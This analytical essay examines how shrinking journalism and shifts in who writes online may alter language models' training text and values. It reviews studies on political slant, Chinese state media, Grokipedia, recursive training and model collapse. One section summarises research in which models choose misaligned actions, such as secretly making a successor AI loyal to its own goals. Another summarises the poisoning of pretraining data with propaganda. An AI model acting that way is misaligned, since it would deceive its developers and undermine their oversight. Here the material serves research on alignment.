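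Automatic translation can hide the loss of reporters who work in Spanish. Suppose a Miami newsroom translates an English story about rising rents instead of reporting one in Spanish. The number of Spanish pages stays the same, and the facts may be accurate. But an English-speaking reporter chose which tenants to interview, and may not have thought to ask whether the landlord provides leases in Spanish. More of the Spanish text in the training corpus then comes from English-speaking reporters.

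### From opinions to published text

It is uncertain how much a journalist's politics affect the news. Hassell, Holbein and Miles (2020), in *There Is No Liberal Media Bias in Which News Stories Political Journalists Choose to Cover*, used a field experiment to test one early step, the choice of what to cover. They emailed thousands of American political journalists in the name of an invented state legislative candidate, asking whether they would like to discuss the campaign. The researchers randomly varied only the candidate's politics, from conservative Republican to progressive Democrat.

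In the email experiment, the journalists showed no detectable bias for or against either party's candidates. This is strong evidence because the emails tested what journalists did when they didn't know anyone was studying them. A separate experiment, which asked journalists to choose between pairs of imaginary candidates, had the same result. Yet most of the journalists were to the left of the average Twitter user, judging by the accounts they followed there.

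However, the experiment covers only whether a reporter takes an interest in a candidate. A reporter can interview both candidates and still ask one harder questions, or describe the same policy as "tax relief" in one story and "tax cuts for the rich" in another. The experiment also doesn't cover issues that don't involve a candidate.

Other research does find partisan differences at later steps. Patterson and Donsbach (1996), in *News Decisions*, asked journalists in five countries how they would handle hypothetical stories, and found that their choices were only modestly related to their own politics. Larcinese, Puglisi and Snyder (2011), in *Partisan Bias in Economic News*, found that when unemployment was high, American newspapers that usually endorsed Democrats covered it more under Republican presidents than under Democratic ones, relative to papers that usually endorsed Republicans.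 These results are compatible with the field experiment, because reporters may be fair about whom they call back while their newspapers differ in which problems they emphasize.

The unemployment study can't separate reporters' opinions from those of editors, owners and readers. *What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010) measured how closely newspapers' wording resembled that of Republican or Democratic members of Congress. Readers' preferences accounted for about 20% of the variation in slant between papers, and the owner's identity for far less. A newspaper in a liberal city may therefore sound liberal mainly because its readers are liberal.

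Owners seem to matter more in local television. *Local News and National Politics* (Martin and McCrain, 2019) studied stations before and after one large company bought them. Compared with other stations in the same markets, their coverage moved to the right and replaced some local politics with national politics. The stations also lost a few viewers, which suggests that audience demand didn't drive the change. This supports a worry more common on the left, that a few wealthy owners can shift a great deal of news at once, whatever their reporters believe. According to the foreword to the book by Willnat and colleagues, regulators can pressure owners whose main business is outside news, since those owners may have far more to lose in that business.

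Professional norms also limit how much of a journalist's opinion gets into print. *Journalists Sense Turmoil in Their Industry Amid Continued Passion for Their Work* (Gottfried, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 11,889 American journalists and found that 82% thought journalists should keep their own views out of their reporting, though only 55% thought they largely managed it. It also found that 55% of journalists thought not every side always deserves equal coverage, compared with 22% of the public.

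Reporters also say they have less freedom than they used to. In 1971 and 1982, 60% of journalists in the American Journalist survey said they had "almost complete freedom" to choose their stories. The share fell to 33.6% by 2013 and was 35% in 2022. If they are right, their personal politics should affect the news less now than in 1971, even though the profession has become more one-sided.

Most influencers, by contrast, don't have to follow any editorial standards, according to Middle Tennessee State University. Their audiences may restrain them or push them further. In Pew's 2025 survey, 39% of people who regularly got news from influencers, and 52% of those aged 50 and over, said a major reason was that the influencer shared their opinions or values. In Pew's sample, 59% of influencers earn money from their accounts, so many have a financial reason not to disappoint those followers.

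### Why the spread may change more than the average

Boxell and colleagues proposed a bargaining formula in which printed slant is a compromise between writer and newspaper. We can use it to illustrate how these differences might affect the text. Suppose every left-leaning writer wants to publish at −0.6, every right-leaning writer at +0.6, and everyone else at 0. Suppose also that newspapers want a slant of 0 and care about slant three times as much as their reporters do, while influencers publish whatever they like. These numbers are invented, but the shares of each group come from the two surveys, with Democrats counted as left-leaning and Republicans as right-leaning.

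| | Journalists | Influencers |
|---|---|---|
| Average preferred slant | −0.20 | +0.04 |
| Average published slant | −0.05 | +0.04 |
| Most slanted text that anyone publishes | 0.15 from the center | 0.6 from the center |

The groups' opinions differ by 0.23 before rounding, but their published texts differ by only about 0.09. Replacing all the journalists with influencers would therefore move the average less than half as far as the opinion surveys suggest. However, the extremes would be four times as far from the center, and almost half of the writers would publish there.

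Researchers who compare only the average slant of old and new text could miss most of this change, even though a model would learn very different ways of writing about politics from each. The calculation depends on the assumption that newspapers pull reporters toward the center. A newspaper with a strong slant would pull its reporters toward that slant instead, and they would differ less from influencers.

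### Less reporting and more self-description

Some of the best-supported differences are not obviously partisan. Rebuild Local News' *New Local Journalist Index Reveals 2026 Data on Local News Crisis* estimates that the United States has the equivalent of 7.8 full-time local journalists per 100,000 residents, down from about 40 in 2002. The group, which campaigns for public support of local news, produced the index with Muck Rack, a company that sells public relations software.

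They also examined 4.2 million articles from the first three months of 2026. In 77% of counties, they found no education article that named a local community. The figure was 76% for health and 82% for transportation. These percentages are probably too high, because the researchers could confirm a local setting for only 181,949 of the articles, about 4%. A school board story that their software couldn't place on the map would count as missing. But even if they missed half the relevant stories, many counties would have had very little written about their schools in those three months.

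Crime takes up a larger share of the news where reporters are scarce. In counties with fewer than five journalists per 100,000 residents, nearly one local article in five was about crime and justice, a share roughly 50% higher than in counties with more journalists. Crime's share can rise even when the number of crime stories falls. For example, a county's local outlets might publish 200 articles a year, 26 of them about crime, and after layoffs publish only 80, 15 of them about crime. Crime coverage would have fallen by 42% and everything else by 63%, so crime's share would have risen from 13% to 19%.

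One likely reason is that police departments send out ready-made accounts of arrests, while a story about a failing school may take a reporter several weeks. If so, much of the surviving crime coverage relies on the police version of events. People on the left and the right may both want reporters to talk to someone besides the police press officer. Those on the left may worry that this coverage treats suspects unfairly, and those on the right may worry that nobody is checking whether the city is hiding a rise in crime.

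The same thing can happen with companies' products. Readers used to learn from magazine reviewers, independent technical authors and people on forums that, for example, one router breaks more often than a cheaper rival. With fewer reviews and forum questions, a model may learn more from makers' accounts of how their products work and less about which ones owners find disappointing. The evidence for this is indirect, because nobody appears to have counted independent and company-written explanations of the same products over time.

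### How strong is the evidence for each skew?

The table below shows how strong the evidence is that each skew is developing in new public text. "Moderate" means researchers have measured the change in outlets or articles, though with gaps. "Weak" means the case rests mainly on writers' characteristics, a few examples, or an inference from related evidence. The ratings do not cover the values of trained models.

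| Possible skew | Direction | Evidence | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party balance of news writers | From mostly Democratic and independent toward more open conservatives | Weak, because the surveys use different measures | A left-leaning majority among influencers who declare nothing |
| Open partisanship | More text that takes a side, on both left and right | Weak for text, stronger for how influencers present themselves | Subscribers who pay for neutral newsletters |
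| Blind spots in newsrooms | Less notice of conservative concerns as Republican journalists disappear | Weak for coverage; the field experiment found no bias in the choice of candidates | Hiring from a wider range of backgrounds |
| Influence of large owners | Toward the owner's politics, to the right in the television study | Moderate for local television, weak for newspapers | Sales to local or nonprofit owners |
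| Gender | More men writing about news and software | Weak, because the balance differs by subject | Growth in public relations and in creator fields where women dominate |
| Place | Less from poor and rural counties, and fewer suburban papers | Moderate | Startups outside the big cities, such as a new nonprofit that covers southern Illinois |
| Language | Less original local reporting in Spanish | Weak | New Spanish-language newsrooms, as opposed to translations |
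| Original local reporting | Less, especially on schools, health and transport | Moderate | Public or charitable money for reporters' salaries |
| Self-description | More text by companies and officials about themselves | Weak; employment figures point this way, but nobody has counted the words | Developers giving independent reporting more weight in training |
| Product information | Fewer independent explanations and comparisons | Weak | AI companies paying for independent tests, or users publishing solutions they found in private chats |

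## Does changing the training text change a model's values?

Changing a model's training text can change the stances in its answers, as researchers have shown by training copies of the same model on different text and asking them the same questions. But the experiments so far changed the text more abruptly, or with more coordination, than a gradual loss of paid writers would. In some of them, later training also removed most of the effect. All of this evidence is about pretraining and post-training, the last two steps between writers' jobs and a model's values.

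### How closely models match their training text

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compares six public training datasets, four for pretraining and two for post-training, with models trained on them. The models are from the OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia families. The researchers took between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each dataset and had language models label each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

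Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. For each right-leaning document, the pretraining datasets had between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning ones, while the two post-training datasets had about 4.5 and 6.3. Only about 5.4% of the pretraining documents and 2.5% of the post-training documents leaned either way. Left-leaning documents focused more on minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, and right-leaning ones on taxes, Christianity and gun laws. A change in the balance between them could therefore affect both a model's political leaning and which subjects it covers well.

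The labels are only moderately accurate. On news articles that people had already labeled, the classifier found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. On a much smaller set of documents from a training corpus, it found 89% and 81%, respectively. Because it missed a larger share of left-leaning text in both tests, the true imbalance could be larger than reported. False alarms are also a concern because about 95% of the pretraining documents were neutral, and mislabeling even one in a hundred of them would add a lot to the small left and right groups. The researchers also checked the known politics of the news outlets in three of the datasets, which didn't depend on the classifier, and found an imbalance in the same direction.

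They then scored each dataset's stance on eight policy issues, including immigration, welfare and environmental protection:

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

Here S is the number of documents that support a policy and O is the number that oppose it. If 300 documents support a larger welfare state and 100 oppose it, the score is 0.5. The researchers scored the models using 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party, and collected 2,160 answers to each statement under different wordings. The average correlation between the datasets' scores and the models' scores was 0.88. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise and fall together perfectly from issue to issue.

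That figure averages seven pairings of a model with a dataset, and each pairing has only eight data points, one per issue. With eight points, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Pythia's fell short at 0.66. Falcon 2's was 0.88, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.46 to 0.98. Correlation also doesn't measure how strong a model's stances are. If they all became half as strong, their correlation with the training data would stay the same, so the 0.88 doesn't indicate how far a model would move if left-leaning documents became rarer.

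Something else could also shape both the data and the models. The stances in the four pretraining datasets are nearly the same, with an average correlation of 0.96, so OLMo 3's answers would probably match Falcon 2's training data about as well as its own. If most people who write online favor protecting the environment, and so do most people who write examples for post-training, a model could acquire that stance from post-training alone and still match its pretraining data. The best evidence against this explanation is that the OLMo 3 base model's stances had a correlation of at least 0.91 with its pretraining data before any post-training. But a language model labeled the documents' stances, and its own tendencies could have improved the match. Ceron and colleagues describe their result as an association, and only an experiment can show that changing the text changes the model.

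### An experiment with Chinese state media

*State media control influences large language models*, a 2026 *Nature* article by Waight, Yang and colleagues, includes such an experiment among its six linked studies. For the five studies that concern China, the researchers collected about 730,000 articles that the Chinese government had scripted or had selected for an official app. They call these articles state-coordinated media.

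| What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|
| Compared state-coordinated articles with 189 million Chinese documents in a public training corpus | 1.64% of the documents shared long passages with the articles |
| Gave commercial models the first half of 20-word phrases typical of the articles | The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word |
| Gave an open model extra pretraining on scripted articles | Its answers became more favorable to China's government |
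| Asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English | Human judges picked the Chinese answer as more favorable 75.3% of the time for questions about China, and 52.8% for other questions |
| Asked commercial models real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party | The Chinese answers were again more favorable |
| Compared answers in English and in the national language for 37 countries | Answers in the national language were more favorable to the government where the press was less free |

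The researchers needed a model that had seen almost no Chinese state media, so they did the extra pretraining on Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained on very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted articles, a second on other state-controlled news on the same topics and from the same years, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They saved each copy after every 6,400 documents, gave all the saved versions the same English-language post-training, and asked them, in Chinese, 144 questions about China. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer was more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's answer. If the extra text had no effect, GPT-4o would judge the new answer more favorable about half the time.

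After training on 6,400 scripted articles, answers were more favorable almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favorable, but less so. When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model and the copy trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages both said yes. The copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles said that China is a democratic country. The copies had the same starting point, post-training and questions, so the difference in text must have caused the difference in answers. The effect remained after post-training, although that post-training was in English and didn't concern Chinese politics.

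Evidence about commercial models is less direct because outsiders can't retrain them. The comparison between languages assumes that a model draws more heavily on Chinese training text when it is asked a question in Chinese. It can't fully separate state influence from the possibility that Chinese writers in general are kinder to China. The pattern was stronger in larger models, with the Chinese answer being the more favorable one in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus.

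The 37-country study addresses part of this problem by comparing countries with different levels of press freedom. It covers only languages with at least 70% of their speakers in one country, such as Uzbek, Polish and Icelandic, so that the country's own media are likely to supply much of the text about its politics. In countries with the freest press, such as Iceland, answers in the national language were about as favorable as answers in English, or slightly less so. They should have been more favorable if people simply wrote more kindly about their own country in their own language. Comparing with Spanish or Chinese instead of English gave the same result. However, countries with a controlled press differ from Iceland in many other ways, including how much independent text exists in their languages.

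All of these commercial models are now old, but Waight and colleagues report that they replicated the memorization, language and 37-country results with the newest models available at publication. They present the comparisons on a companion website.

### Why extra training exaggerates the effect

The Llama 2 experiment overstates what a slow change in the web would do. The scripted articles came at the end of pretraining, and later text usually influences a model more than earlier text. The model had also learned little Chinese beforehand, so little other text offset the articles. In an ordinary corpus, pages by many other writers would dilute them. The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favorable, so a slightly warmer sentence counts as much as a complete reversal.

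The articles were also unusually uniform. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it produces a lot of text, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and used mostly in one country. A thousand newsletter writers who disagree with one another produce plenty of text but no consistent message. Press offices are closer to the Chinese case. A city government describes its housing plan in the same approved words in every release, and other sites may copy them. Such copying was extensive in China, since only 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news site. If companies and officials publish more about themselves, models might therefore change more than if partisan newsletters grew by the same amount, though no study appears to have compared the two.

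### Two encyclopedias on the same subjects

When a press officer replaces a reporter, the subject often stays the same and only the writer changes. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with encyclopedias, matching 52,304 Wikipedia articles with articles on Grokipedia, which xAI's language model Grok writes. The researchers further trained one copy of the open model Qwen3-8B on the political text from Wikipedia and another on the text from Grokipedia. Simulated users with different politics then argued with each copy for five turns, and other language models judged whether it accepted their arguments.

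The original model accepted arguments from left-wing users more readily than from right-wing users. Training on Wikipedia preserved this tilt, with left-wing users ahead by 13.1 percentage points. Training on Grokipedia nearly eliminated the gap, leaving right-wing users ahead by 1.2 points. In the same experiment on a model four times as large, the left-wing users' advantage fell from 8.6 points to 0.1.

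This is good evidence that the choice of source can matter even when the subjects are the same. It doesn't show which difference between the encyclopedias was responsible, since Grokipedia's articles differ in their cited sources and author as well as their slant. The experiment also measures how a model treats other people's arguments, which is only indirectly related to the stances in its own answers. Like the Chinese experiment, it concentrated the new text at the end of training.

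### Stories about good and bad AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) mixed new text into pretraining from the beginning. It is about how AI systems behave, not party politics, but it is one of the few studies to change pretraining and then test whether the effect lasts. The researchers compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary web text plus AI-generated news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction and other documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents described AI systems behaving well in difficult situations, and the other's described them behaving badly.

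The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning it went against what the AI's developers or users wanted. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The added documents covered the situations in one group of scenarios but not those in a second.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, situations in the added documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
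|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary web text plus stories of badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary web text plus stories of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Training on stories of well-behaved AI greatly reduced misaligned choices, even in situations the stories didn't describe. All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards, when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model also trained on stories of well-behaved AI.

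The stories of badly behaved AI had no matching long-term effect. After post-training, the model trained on them made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that clear examples of bad behavior early in training may make it easier for post-training to target that behavior. When other versions of the experiment added the documents only toward the end of pretraining, some of the harm lasted. A shift in training text can therefore have a lasting effect in one direction but not the other, and a viewpoint that becomes more common on the web won't necessarily become more common in a finished model.

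The filtered model is probably the most relevant to changes in journalism, because it shows the effect of removing existing text. The filter flagged about 9% of the pretraining documents, and replacing them with other web text reduced misaligned choices by 14 points. The other results are harder to apply. The researchers generated about 2,800 documents for each question in the first group, which is far more targeted than any change in employment would be. Those documents also describe AI assistants, the same character the model plays. A newspaper story about rising rents doesn't describe AI assistants, so it would likely affect an assistant's values less.

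Post-training was also less likely to undo the effect because its safety examples mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests from users, not AI systems that deceive their developers. The experiment is therefore best seen as a test of what happens to a value that post-training mostly doesn't address.

### Compassion for animals

Compassion for animals is another value that ordinary post-training seldom addresses. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) further trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on a few thousand AI-generated documents, such as institutional reports in which considering animals' welfare led to better results. They trained another copy on a similar number of example conversations in which an assistant answered questions compassionately. Then they tested both with 26 questions about farming, wildlife, research and other situations.

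The copy trained on documents scored 77%, and the copy trained on conversations scored 40%. The researchers then trained both on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. After 2,500 examples the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%, and after 5,000 they were 52.2% and 51.7%, too close to tell apart.

The documents' advantage had clearly faded, but the compassion hadn't necessarily disappeared. Both scores rose between 2,500 and 5,000 examples, and both models in the comparison had learned compassion in some form. In a separate test, a model trained on animal-welfare documents also became more compassionate toward humans than one trained on documents about urban density. This difference remained after ordinary instruction training.

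It is unclear why Tice and colleagues' effect lasted and this one mostly didn't. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect the order of training, because they started with a model that had already gone through post-training. That can't be the whole explanation, since in another of their experiments they started with the base model and ordinary instruction training still greatly reduced its compassion. The amount of text may matter more. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens, roughly a thousand times the 5.1 million in the animal study, and spread them throughout pretraining, where the model could connect them with everything else it was learning.

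Even text spread throughout pretraining doesn't always have a lasting effect. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that trace amounts of slanted text shifted base models' preferences, but that the larger models kept less than 15% of the effect after post-training.

That result leaves open whether larger models are more or less sensitive to their pretraining. The largest model in that study had 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial models have. Grokipedia also had a smaller effect on the larger of the two Qwen models. On the other hand, Tice and colleagues cite research suggesting that pretraining has a more lasting effect on larger models, and the larger commercial models in the Chinese study showed more of the pattern expected from training on state media. Until someone repeats these experiments on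 a model as large as current commercial ones, it will be hard to know how much users would notice a shift in pretraining.

### The case that post-training matters more

Developers can use post-training to change the values a base model picks up from the web. If this works well, a drift in web text might make no difference to the finished model. Three kinds of evidence support this view.

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) put questions from a large American election survey to the base and post-trained versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They placed the answers on a scale where strong Democrats averaged about −3 and strong Republicans about +4 in 2022. The base versions of Falcon and Qwen were near the center, and the base version of Llama was at −1.7. After post-training, all three models were at around −2.75, close to the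 average strong Democrat. The researchers concluded that post-training creates or greatly amplifies the models' partisan lean, and that pretraining data isn't its main source.

This result is compatible with Ceron and colleagues' finding that the OLMo 3 base model already leaned the same way as its later versions, although the two seem to conflict. Base models answer survey questions inconsistently, and a mixture of liberal and conservative answers averages out near the center. But a weak lean can follow the same pattern across issues as a strong one, and the two would then correlate despite their difference in strength. Pretraining may therefore set the direction of many stances, while post-training makes them stronger and more consistent. It is also possible that the three model families Aldahoul and colleagues compared differ from OLMo 3.

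Post-training can also change a model's stance quickly. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used 550 questions on 11 topics to track the answers of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models as they were trained on two popular sets of example conversations. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised the probability that a small Llama model gave a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of AI-generated instructions and answers, hardly changed that probability but raised the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 15 points. The next stage of post-training, which teaches a model to prefer better answers to worse ones, usually changed these stances much less, because the better and worse answers in ordinary datasets tend to express similar values. When the researchers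 built a dataset in which those values differed sharply, this stage could change a model's stances too.

Finally, developers can override the viewpoints a model learns from the web. When Waight and colleagues compared answers from GPT-4o with those from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model subject to Chinese regulations, DeepSeek's answer was more favorable to China for 99% of the questions. DeepSeek may also have used different pretraining text, so the regulations may not explain the whole difference. In a clearer case, xAI acknowledged in 2025 that a change to Grok's response software had steered the chatbot toward a specific political topic. A change like that takes effect immediately, while a shift in who writes might take a decade to reach the same number of users.

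A developer that keeps testing its models could even correct a drift without knowing about it. Suppose text on the web becomes more hostile to immigration, and the next base model's answers do too. If the developer trains the model until it passes a test for balanced answers about immigration, the released model will be about as balanced as the last one and will have needed only slightly more training.

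### Why post-training may not override everything

Post-training has the greatest effect on the topics that its examples and tests cover. Anthropic's test of political balance covers 150 topics, which probably include most of the disputes that could bring the company bad press, but text can carry a viewpoint on far more subjects than that. Few developers are likely to test whether a model mentions tenants when it explains a redevelopment plan, or whether it treats a manufacturer's account of a router's faults as complete. Training on the tested topics may carry over to others, as the stories of well-behaved AI did, but a general habit of presenting both sides won't help on a subject where the model knows only one side.

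Post-training can also introduce values that nobody chose. Training on WildChat made models more neutral about immigration, probably because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. People who train a model on WildChat usually want it to hold a good conversation and may not think about immigration. The two post-training datasets that Ceron and colleagues examined were more lopsided than any of the pretraining datasets, although they contained much less political text.

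A model that gives balanced answers may still retain what it learned in pretraining. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 unfinished sentences to the base and post-trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The base model completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people" and "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". The post-trained model described Medicare for All neutrally and listed arguments on both sides of the abortion debate.

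Tam then measured a pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguishes tweets by Republican members of Congress from those by Democrats. Scores on this pattern varied less than a quarter as much in the post-trained model as in the base model, but the pattern was still there. In earlier work, artificially strengthening it had made the post-trained model's writing more partisan, though not always in the expected direction. Tam argues that post-training disconnected the partisan material from the model's answers without removing it, and that the material could resurface if a model infers a user's party and answers to match. The base model's scores are hard to interpret because Tam derived the pattern from the post-trained version. The study also covers only one small model from 2024, and newer post-training methods may remove more of the partisan material.

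If Tam is right, a model's balanced answer to a direct political question is poor evidence of what it will write in other circumstances. A request for a short story about a landlord, or for a summary of a long report, doesn't obviously call for presenting both sides, so the details in the model's response could depend more on its pretraining text.

The experiments allow a very rough estimate of how much a change in writers might affect users. In the earlier example about council meetings, replacing 10% of a corpus with new writing reduced mentions of residents' objections by 2.4 percentage points. Tice and colleagues' models kept about 70% of their original difference after post-training (25 of 36 points), while the larger models in Graf and colleagues' study kept less than 15%. If the base model matched its corpus exactly and post-training preserved between 15% and 70% of the change, the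 assistant would mention objections 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points less often, which nobody would notice in ordinary use.

For a subject with no old text, such as a kind of rent control that a country introduces in 2027, the base model could show the full 24-point difference. The same calculation then gives a drop of between 4 and 17 points. A 4-point drop might be hard to detect, but with a 17-point drop, about one answer in six would no longer mention tenants' objections to a policy or project.

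## What changes when models learn from text by earlier models?

A retired teacher who starts a newsletter about the town council draws its opinions from their own life, whereas a model draws on what it learned from an earlier corpus. The model's habits can then reach any later model that trains on its text. AI-generated text already appears on about 24% of crawled pages, and Visokay and colleagues conclude that earlier models increasingly shape the style and norms of newer ones. This turns the chain from writers' jobs to models' values into a loop, because the effects of one company's post-training can end up in another company's pretraining data.

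This loop could shift the average opinion in a corpus, remove minority views, or make texts sound alike without changing what they argue. Suppose ten columnists write about rent control. Four support it, four oppose it, and two think the council should ignore rents and build on the station car park. Their average stance is neutral. If a chatbot nudges one of the last two to support rent control and the other to oppose it, the average is still neutral, but nobody proposes building on the car park. If all ten keep their opinions and use the chatbot just to polish their prose, only the style changes.

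### A simple model of the loop

A formula can show how the loop might affect the average stance. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an account of how any company trains its models:

next v = (1 − a)h + a·v + b

Here h is the average stance of human-written text, v is the current model's stance, a is the AI-generated share of the corpus, and b is the bias that each round of training adds. Over many rounds, v settles at

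h + b/(1 − a)

Suppose each round adds a bias b of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to +1. If a is 0.25, the model settles 0.13 away from the human average. If a is 0.75, it settles 0.40 away, four times b, because each model also inherits three quarters of its predecessor's bias.

A change in human writing still gets through in full. If people's own writing moves by 0.2, the model eventually moves by 0.2 too, whatever the value of a. AI-generated text only delays this, since it still carries the older stance. After n rounds, the share of the shift that has reached the model is 1 − aⁿ:

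| AI share of the corpus | Lasting offset | Human shift passed on after one round | After three rounds | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 75% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 50% | 88% | 97% |
| 0.75 | 0.40 | 25% | 58% | 76% |

Losing paid writers raises a, the AI-generated share of the corpus, even if the amount of AI-generated text stays the same. If a corpus has 75 human pages and 25 AI-generated ones, and half the human pages disappear, a rises from 0.25 to 0.40 and the offset from 0.13 to 0.17. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, argues that such losses could lead to further losses. When checking how a text was made costs more than the check is worth, buyers pay the same for careful work as for cheap imitations, and the careful producers leave first. This is an economic argument rather than a measurement,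 but it gives a reason to expect the AI-generated share to keep rising.

Real training breaks most of the formula's assumptions. People tell a model what to write, so a senator's AI-drafted op-ed carries the senator's stance more than the model's. Many pages mix human and AI sentences. AI-generated text on the web comes from many companies' models, whose biases may cancel out or add up. Corpora keep old text, which slows any shift further. A developer that tests its models for political balance can remove the bias on the topics it tests, so b isn't constant. The formula also treats human opinion as independent of the model, although people read what models write.

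### Model collapse

Early research on this loop studied a more drastic problem than bias. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found that when each model learns from the output of the last, rare content disappears first, and later the output becomes narrow and bears little resemblance to the original data. They called this model collapse.

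Chance alone can cause the early losses. If one document in 1,000 expresses a certain view, a random sample of 1,000 documents will miss that view 37% of the time (0.999 to the thousandth power). A model that learns only from that sample can't pass the view on. Real corpora contain billions of documents, so chance threatens only very rare views, such as those of two tenants in one town. Shumailov and colleagues point out that rare content often concerns marginalized groups.

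In the main experiment in "AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" (2024), researchers trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write continuations, trained the next model on those, and so on. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. When the researchers included a random 10% of the original text in each round of training, performance fell only slightly.

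Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that new text on the web joins the old text instead of replacing it. They trained series of small language models on children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous set, errors grew from round to round. When the new stories joined all the earlier ones, errors stayed level or fell. (The original stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so this experiment tested whether keeping the original data helps, not whether human writing has some special quality.)

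They also proved a version of this result for a much simpler statistical model. If new data replace old, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If data accumulate, round i adds only 1/i² as much error as the first round, and the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first round's error. Some detail can still disappear when data accumulate. In a similar test with pictures of faces, models trained on accumulated data still produced both men and women but no longer seemed to produce glasses and other accessories.

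More recent theory adds a steady supply of new human text. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, proved that under fairly mild conditions the models then converge on the human distribution. The error after t rounds shrinks at least as fast as

t^(−min(p, α))

apart from a small correction when p and α are equal. Here α is the human share of each round's new data, and p is how quickly the model would learn from purely human data. If p is 0.5 and at least half the new data are human, halving this bound takes four times as many rounds. If only a quarter are human, it takes 16 times as many. They also proved that if the human data have a fixed bias, the models converge on that bias.

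This agrees with the simple formula that human shifts pass through in full, but more slowly as AI's share grows. The two differ about the lasting offset because the proof has no equivalent of b. It assumes that a model with enough data learns its corpus correctly, whereas developers deliberately move a model away from its corpus in post-training. Even without such a bias, *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) constructs mathematical cases in which models collapse quickly although the original data remain. Still, general collapse looks unlikely as long as people keep writing and developers keep their old text.

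### Bias over repeated training

A model can become more biased without collapsing. In *Bias Amplification* (2024), Wang, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote a new version of each article, and they trained the next model on only those versions. They repeated this for ten rounds and used a separate classifier to measure the articles' political leaning.

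Before the experiment began, only about 5% of GPT-2's articles were classified as left-leaning. After it was trained on the balanced human articles, 54% of its output was right-leaning. That share peaked at 68% in the sixth round, while centrist articles stayed at around 35%, leaving almost none on the left. When the researchers included 10% of the human articles in every round, or kept all the earlier data, the right-leaning share after ten rounds was only about 42%.

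Wang, Wu and colleagues then started with centrist articles only. With 10% human text in each round, the centrist share of the output rose from 73% to 88%. All the human articles were centrist, so the model was moving closer to its human data, as both the formula and the convergence proof predict. The researchers instead interpret the rise as bias that human data failed to prevent. Their stronger evidence is the model's rightward drift when it started with balanced articles, and keeping human text largely stopped that drift.

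Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, ran a similar test for gender bias with 27,752 professional biographies and a small Qwen model. After each round, they measured how unequally the model recognized the occupations of men and women. The model generated training text either by continuing the openings of real biographies or by writing new ones after seeing three examples. The table also gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns 25%.

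| Round | Gender gap, continued biographies | MMLU | Gender gap, new biographies | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 13.2 | 42% | 13.2 | 42% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42% | 16.4 | 41% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 40% | 18.8 | 39% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 36% | 15.6 | 29% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32% | 13.5 | 25% |

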